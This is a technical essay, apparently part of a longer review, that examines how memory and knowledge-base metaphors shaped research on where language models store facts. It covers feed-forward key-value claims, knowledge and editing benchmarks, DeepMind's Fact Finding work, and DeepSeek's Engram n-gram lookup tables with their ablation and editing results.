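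A method that misses planted information is unlikely to find information that nobody planted. Success is harder to interpret, since facts from pretraining may not behave like facts that researchers add later. Deeb and Roger found that tests on added facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is, and a search that finds every planted detail might likewise look more thorough than it is.

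## How memory metaphors direct research and model design

Someone who believes that feed-forward layers hold facts will look for facts there, test them one at a time, and perhaps try to build a better place to store them. Memory metaphors have guided research in each of these ways, and some of the steps can be traced in published papers.

### From evidence to proof

In 2020 Geva and colleagues found that the keys in a feed-forward layer respond to particular kinds of text, such as text about time ranges. Two years later Meng and colleagues reported evidence that factual associations "correspond to localized, directly-editable computations".

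In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues treat this evidence as proof. They write that Meng and colleagues' paper was "the first to prove" that models like GPT store facts in modules that an engineer can edit locally, although they quote the paper's original wording two sentences later. They also misreport the causal tracing results, saying that the middle feed-forward layers had an effect of 8.7 per cent, compared with 1.6 for attention, and that this proves facts are mainly in the feed-forward layers. In Meng and colleagues' results, 8.7 points was the effect of restoring the whole residual stream, which carries the output of both kinds of layer. The effect for feed-forward outputs alone was 6.6 points, which is still larger than the effect for attention, but by a smaller margin than the survey reports.

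Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and colleagues are more careful. They write that feed-forward layers "can be interpreted as" key-value memory, and they call the supposed division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers a "commonly held mechanistic hypothesis". They don't say that it is a hypothesis in the part about editing.

By November 2026, the claim that feed-forward layers store facts had become a background assumption. In a paper on making thousands of sequential edits, Liu and colleagues write that "factual knowledge is often stored in feed-forward networks" as key-value associative memories, and cite Geva and colleagues. "Often" is a hedge, but Geva and colleagues' annotators had found patterns in text, not facts. Liu and colleagues also cite Meng and colleagues for the view that early feed-forward layers begin the retrieval, but Meng and colleagues' account was about the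 middle layers. The passage doesn't mention Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where edits work.

None of this affects Liu and colleagues' algebra, which would work on any matrix. The background claim matters because it determines which matrix they edit. They follow it with "Thus" and say that mainstream methods edit the second matrix of early feed-forward layers.

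The earlier papers share the blame. Geva and colleagues put the strong version of their claim in their title, and Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood where and how a model stores facts, which is a much stronger claim than "finding evidence". *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* similarly strengthens its claim within one paragraph. It first calls the key-value view "widely hypothesized", then cites knowledge neurons as evidence for it and causal tracing as "further validation". The paragraph mentions neither Hase and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues, who had found that the method for identifying knowledge neurons identifies grammar neurons just as readily.

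A citation trail can show that an idea influenced later work and that its wording changed, but not what the field would have done without the idea. Model-editing methods have to change some weight matrix, and feed-forward layers contain most of a typical transformer's parameters, so researchers might well have started with those layers anyway. A handful of papers also can't show how often later work strengthens a claim this way.

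### Tests made of triples

Most benchmarks for knowledge in language models consist of subject–relation–object facts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the facts in the 2019 test by Petroni and colleagues came from four sources: two sets of facts about people, places and other subjects, a collection of common-sense statements, and quiz questions rewritten as sentences with a blank. Each answer had to be a single token, which ruled out answers such as "New York City". The best model, BERT-large, ranked the right answer first 74.5 per cent of the time for relations that pair each subject with one object. It did poorly on relations that pair a subject with many objects, such as an author with their works.

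The facts best suited to the fill-in-the-blank test were those that would fit a table with one value per row. This is weak evidence that the model works like such a table, because a blank with many right answers is harder for any kind of predictor to fill.

Benchmarks for editing follow the metaphor even more closely. A method scores well if the model gives the new answer to reworded questions and its answers about other subjects stay the same, both of which a well-designed database would guarantee.

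Much of the evidence against the knowledge-base view comes from these benchmarks, even though they were built around that metaphor. On the ripple-effect tests, for example, methods that edit weights averaged below 50 per cent, as Zhang and colleagues report, and stating the new fact in the prompt did best.

The bias comes more from what triples leave out. For example, an editing method could score perfectly on tests of facts while damaging a model's ability to recognize when a joke is out of place.

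The scoring can also depart from the metaphor it is based on. On a dataset called ZsRE, the score for unrelated questions is the percentage that the edited model answers correctly. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *EngramEdit* that this includes questions the model answered wrongly before the edit. In their tests, the unedited model scored 41.6, and one editing method raised this to 49.9. If changing one row of a database also changed other rows, that would be a fault even if some of the new entries were correct.

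### An attempt to explain pure lookup

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how language models recall facts. The team chose the task of naming the sports of 1,500 athletes because it seemed as close as possible to pure lookup. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model, they isolated five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that reliably turned the tokens of an athlete's name into the right sport. But they couldn't explain how these neurons did it.

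In the fourth post, the team argues that this failure shouldn't be surprising:

1. In a task of pure memorisation, old examples don't help with new ones, apart from showing how common each answer is. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for says very little about Donovan Mitchell's.
2. If many examples shared a feature that helped to predict the answer, old examples would help with new ones. So a pure memorisation task has no such features.
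3. The network's intermediate states can therefore represent only shared features that don't help, such as "the first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of features that each belong to one example.
4. Researchers therefore can't break the computation into steps that each have a meaning. They can only write out the whole table of inputs and outputs.

One example of what the team calls a mixture is a neuron that responds with 3 to LeBron James and 1 to Aaron Judge. The neuron is itself a small lookup table, and the network adds up thousands of these tables. This description fits any neuron in any network, as long as the list of inputs is finite. But in a network that recognises images, a neuron's table may also have a simpler description, such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left".

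The third step doesn't account for features that help to find an entry without predicting what it contains. Suppose somebody looks up "James" in an alphabetical list of athletes and their sports. They open it in the middle, see "Lopez", and turn back. "The name comes before L" applies to hundreds of athletes and doesn't indicate their sports, but it's a meaningful step in the search. A network could in principle use features of a name in a similar way.

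Google DeepMind's team partly allows for this. They suggest looking for structure in how a network organises its lookups. One possibility is that each neuron's output is only slightly better than a random guess, but the outputs add up to the right answer. They haven't found an efficient way to search through such hypotheses, because each one they reject has many similar variants. Their argument therefore rules out one style of explanation for pure lookup, but leaves open whether those five layers have some other understandable structure.

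The athlete task also wasn't pure lookup, because the last token of a name predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess would, and a name's cultural origin may help too. The team calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but the plural of "child" has to be memorised. Their argument applies only to the part of a task that the rules don't cover.

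Noroozizadeh and colleagues found geometric memory in graph tasks, where the embeddings came to represent which path a node was on. This isn't a counterexample, because learning the links wasn't pure memorisation. Someone who knows all the links in such a graph except one can narrow the missing link down to one or two possibilities by looking for loose ends. The result shows how hard it is to tell in advance whether a task is pure lookup.

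It explains less about the athletes. Each node in the graph had its own embedding from the start, but an athlete's two-token name has no row of its own in the embedding table. If Pythia places basketball players close together, that might explain what happens after it recognises a name, but it wouldn't explain how five layers map the two tokens to the right position.

### Giving phrases their own rows

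In January 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published Engram, a design that does provide rows for groups of tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, the paper that introduces it, argues that transformers have no built-in way to look up knowledge and have to "simulate retrieval through computation". Its example is the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In an earlier analysis, a model's representation of the phrase's last token meant the country in the first layers, then a royal title, and the person only by layer 6.

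This premise is hard to square with the claim that feed-forward layers already are key-value memories, which the same paper cites with approval. It also needs a qualification, since every transformer begins by looking up tokens in its embedding table. Engram extends the same kind of lookup to n-grams, which are sequences of *n* neighbouring tokens. At "le", the last token of "Space Needle", it would work like this:

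1. Variants of a token that differ only in details such as capital letters get the same number. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this removes 23 per cent of the entries.
2. The program takes the last two tokens, "Need" and "le", and the last three, "Space", "Need" and "le".
3. A hash function, which is a fixed arithmetic formula, turns each n-gram into a row number. Each length has eight hash functions, and each function has its own table, so the program fetches 16 rows.
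4. The program joins the 16 rows into one long vector, *e*.
5. The network compares *e* with the residual stream vector *h* to decide how much of it to use.

The result of the comparison is a number between 0 and 1, called a gate:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *W*<sub>K</sub> is a learned matrix, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, *d* is the length of *h*, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies another transformed version of *e* by the gate, mixes in nearby positions in a small step, and adds the result to the stream.

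Hashing is necessary because about 99,000 tokens could form nearly 10¹⁵ sequences of three, far more than any table has rows. Many n-grams therefore share a row, which programmers call a collision. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes such a row as having to "superimpose the semantics of multiple distinct n-grams". *TF-Engram* (2026) warns that a shared row can mislead the model because its value comes partly from a different phrase. Using eight tables helps because two phrases that share a row in one table will usually have separate rows in the others. The gate may also help by closing when the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context.

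DeepSeek tested the Engram design against a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, only a few of which process each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters and trained on the same text, but the Engram model had fewer of these networks and had 5.7 billion of its parameters in tables. It scored 60.4 on MMLU, compared with 57.4 for the mixture-of-experts model.

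Some other results are odd for a module meant to supply knowledge. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, the score rose only from 19.2 to 19.4. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the score rose from 50.9 to 55.9. DeepSeek's researchers say this is because the tables take over the early layers' work of piecing together common phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. The activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model, which fits this explanation.

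Such gains may not depend on storing knowledge. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) average a model's existing embeddings for the last few tokens and add the result to the stream when the two point in similar directions. Their module needs no training and has no table of its own, so it can't supply new facts, but it raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six small models. Scores rose by at most 0.3 points on PopQA but by up to 6.6 on a set of difficult science questions. McDermott's warning about hopeful names seems to apply to the module's full name, N-gram Memory.

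### Switching the tables off

DeepSeek's researchers also switched off the tables in the finished model. The model kept only 29 per cent of its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, but 93 per cent on a reading comprehension test. They conclude that Engram "acts as the primary repository for parametric knowledge".

The striking difference between the two tests doesn't settle where the network stores facts. If the tables help the network recognise names, silencing them would also block access to facts stored in the other layers. The researchers warn that the network had never trained without the tables' output. The comparison model, which had no tables, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, against 50.7 for the Engram model, so ordinary weights can evidently support nearly the same factual recall when a model is trained without tables.

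DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in its Engram tables, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running it. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) removed the Engram tables from this model and two others with similar designs. The table gives each score before and after removal.

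| Model | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 97.6 → 90.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 95.7 → 94.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 80.8 → 28.5 | 90.8 → 13.0 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

In DeepSeek's model, the drop is largest for obscure facts and small for mathematics, as expected if the tables mainly supply knowledge. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop of 36.8 points on PopQA, using its own test procedure. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

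LongCat's performance collapsed on everything, including mathematics. It adds the vectors it retrieves without a context-dependent gate, and the rest of the network apparently relies on them to process any text. Calling LongCat's tables a knowledge store would be misleading, even though they are lookup tables like DeepSeek's.

A network can also end up barely using its tables. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models that one researcher trained from scratch with a memory based on Engram. During training the gates closed almost completely, to averages between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed its prediction error by less than 0.001, and Vollmer released both models without the tables.

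Vollmer suggests that earlier layers were already combining neighbouring tokens and that collisions made the tables noisy. The gate may also have contributed. As Vollmer writes the formula, the gate compares the stream with a fixed learned vector, whereas DeepSeek's gate compares it with the row just retrieved. Vollmer's gate couldn't distinguish a good match from a collision, so closing it permanently may have been the best option. The optimiser Vollmer configured also never ran. This is one failure under unusual conditions, but it shows that a network may not learn to use a memory that a designer adds.

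### Which predictions hold for a real table

Engram's tables consist of actual rows at exact addresses, so the seven predictions of the knowledge-base metaphor should be most likely to hold here. Several do hold for rows, but most of them still fail for facts.

| Prediction | For the rows of an n-gram | For a fact |
|---|---|---|
| It has a location | Yes, anyone can calculate it from the tokens | No, the location depends on the wording, and other layers supply facts too |
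| A small unit holds it | Partly, in a few rows that other n-grams also use | No, the network has to interpret the rows |
| The memory returns only what someone entered | No, an n-gram absent from the training text still gets rows | No |
| Every question uses the same entry | Yes, if the question contains the n-gram | Only if the words around the name match |
| An engineer can change it alone | Only if no other n-gram shares the rows | Nearly, with careful methods |
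| Deleting it removes it | Yes | No, other parts of the network may still supply the answer |
| Failure to retrieve it means it is absent | No, the gate may be closed | No |

The rows also don't contain facts in human-readable form. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each row is a list of 256 numbers that gradient descent adjusted to improve predictions. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek research touts memory breakthrough, decoupling compute power and RAM pools* describes Engram as "a queryable database of information", but an engineer who looks up the rows for "Space Needle" won't find "Seattle" written in them.

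A row also contributes more in some sentences than in others, whereas a database returns the same entry in full regardless of who requests it. Chen and colleagues followed one row that DeepSeek's model reads for the words "a good". Its gate energy, the sum of the squared gates, was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". When the model answered a question about the author of *The Pianoplayers*, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the tokens of "Pianoplayers".

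The best evidence on editing comes from Cai and colleagues' work with LongCat. They point out that the lookup follows n-grams "rather than facts". A short name like "Alex" forms different two-token sequences in "of Alex" and "does Alex", so a correction made for one wording may not affect the other. A correction to a common n-gram can also change answers unrelated to Alex.

Their method first has the model write several rewordings of each question. It then finds a correction vector that would produce the new answer for all of them, and finally spreads the corrections over the rows by minimising

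$$\|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

*A* records which wording uses which n-gram, *B* contains the corrections, and *U* contains the changes *u*<sub>j</sub> to the n-gram vectors. The penalty λ<sub>j</sub> is larger for short or frequent n-grams, because unrelated text is more likely to use them.

After 2,000 edits on the CounterFact dataset, 99.5 per cent of the edits worked for the original wording and 97 per cent worked for new paraphrases. The score for neighbouring facts fell from 86.8 to 85.2. When the researchers changed only the rows that the original wording uses, almost as many edits worked for that wording, but only 59.1 per cent worked for paraphrases. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks.

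These results come much closer to database behaviour than editing ordinary layers usually does. But the method treats every n-gram as having its own vector, although n-grams share rows in a practical table. Writing the same changes into shared rows would also affect every other phrase that uses those rows. *User as Engram* (2026), which proposes storing facts about individual users in Engram tables, encounters interference of this kind. For more than about 30 facts per user, its method has to optimise all of that user's rows together.

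Edited facts also remained hard to combine. On questions that require several facts in a row, Cai and colleagues' method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered directly, but the method reached nearly three times the accuracy of the best alternative when the model wrote out its reasoning. This may be because a written step contains the name that leads to the edited rows.

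### Costs, benefits and another name for the same design

The addresses in a real lookup table depend only on the text, so a computer can calculate them in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. In DeepSeek's tests, a table with 100 billion parameters slowed text generation by at most 2.8 per cent. A feed-forward layer has no such addresses, so describing it as a lookup table does not provide this benefit.

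The drawback is the space the tables take up, which in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is 203 gigabytes, about 40 per cent of the model's files. Han and colleagues compressed the tables to 51 gigabytes, and the PopQA score fell by only half a point. For a company that runs a large model, the benefit looks worth the space. For a smaller developer, Vollmer's experience is a reason to check whether the gates are open before setting aside the space.

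Built-in tables have also changed what some researchers mean by "memory". Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey counts ordinary weights as one of four kinds of memory. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the weights from pretraining, "even though they encode knowledge", and covers mechanisms that engineers designed as memory, including Engram. A statement about "memory in language models" may now refer only to such mechanisms, so it may not apply to an ordinary feed-forward layer.

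DeepSeek's researchers motivated Engram with the idea that transformers need a place to look up knowledge, but the design may not have required that metaphor. They also trace the design to n-gram statistics, which go back to the 1940s, and compare it to recommender systems, which have long used hashing to fit huge lists of products into smaller tables. In the same month, LongCat's researchers published a similar design, in which hashed n-grams select learned vectors, and presented it as a way to enlarge the embedding layer.
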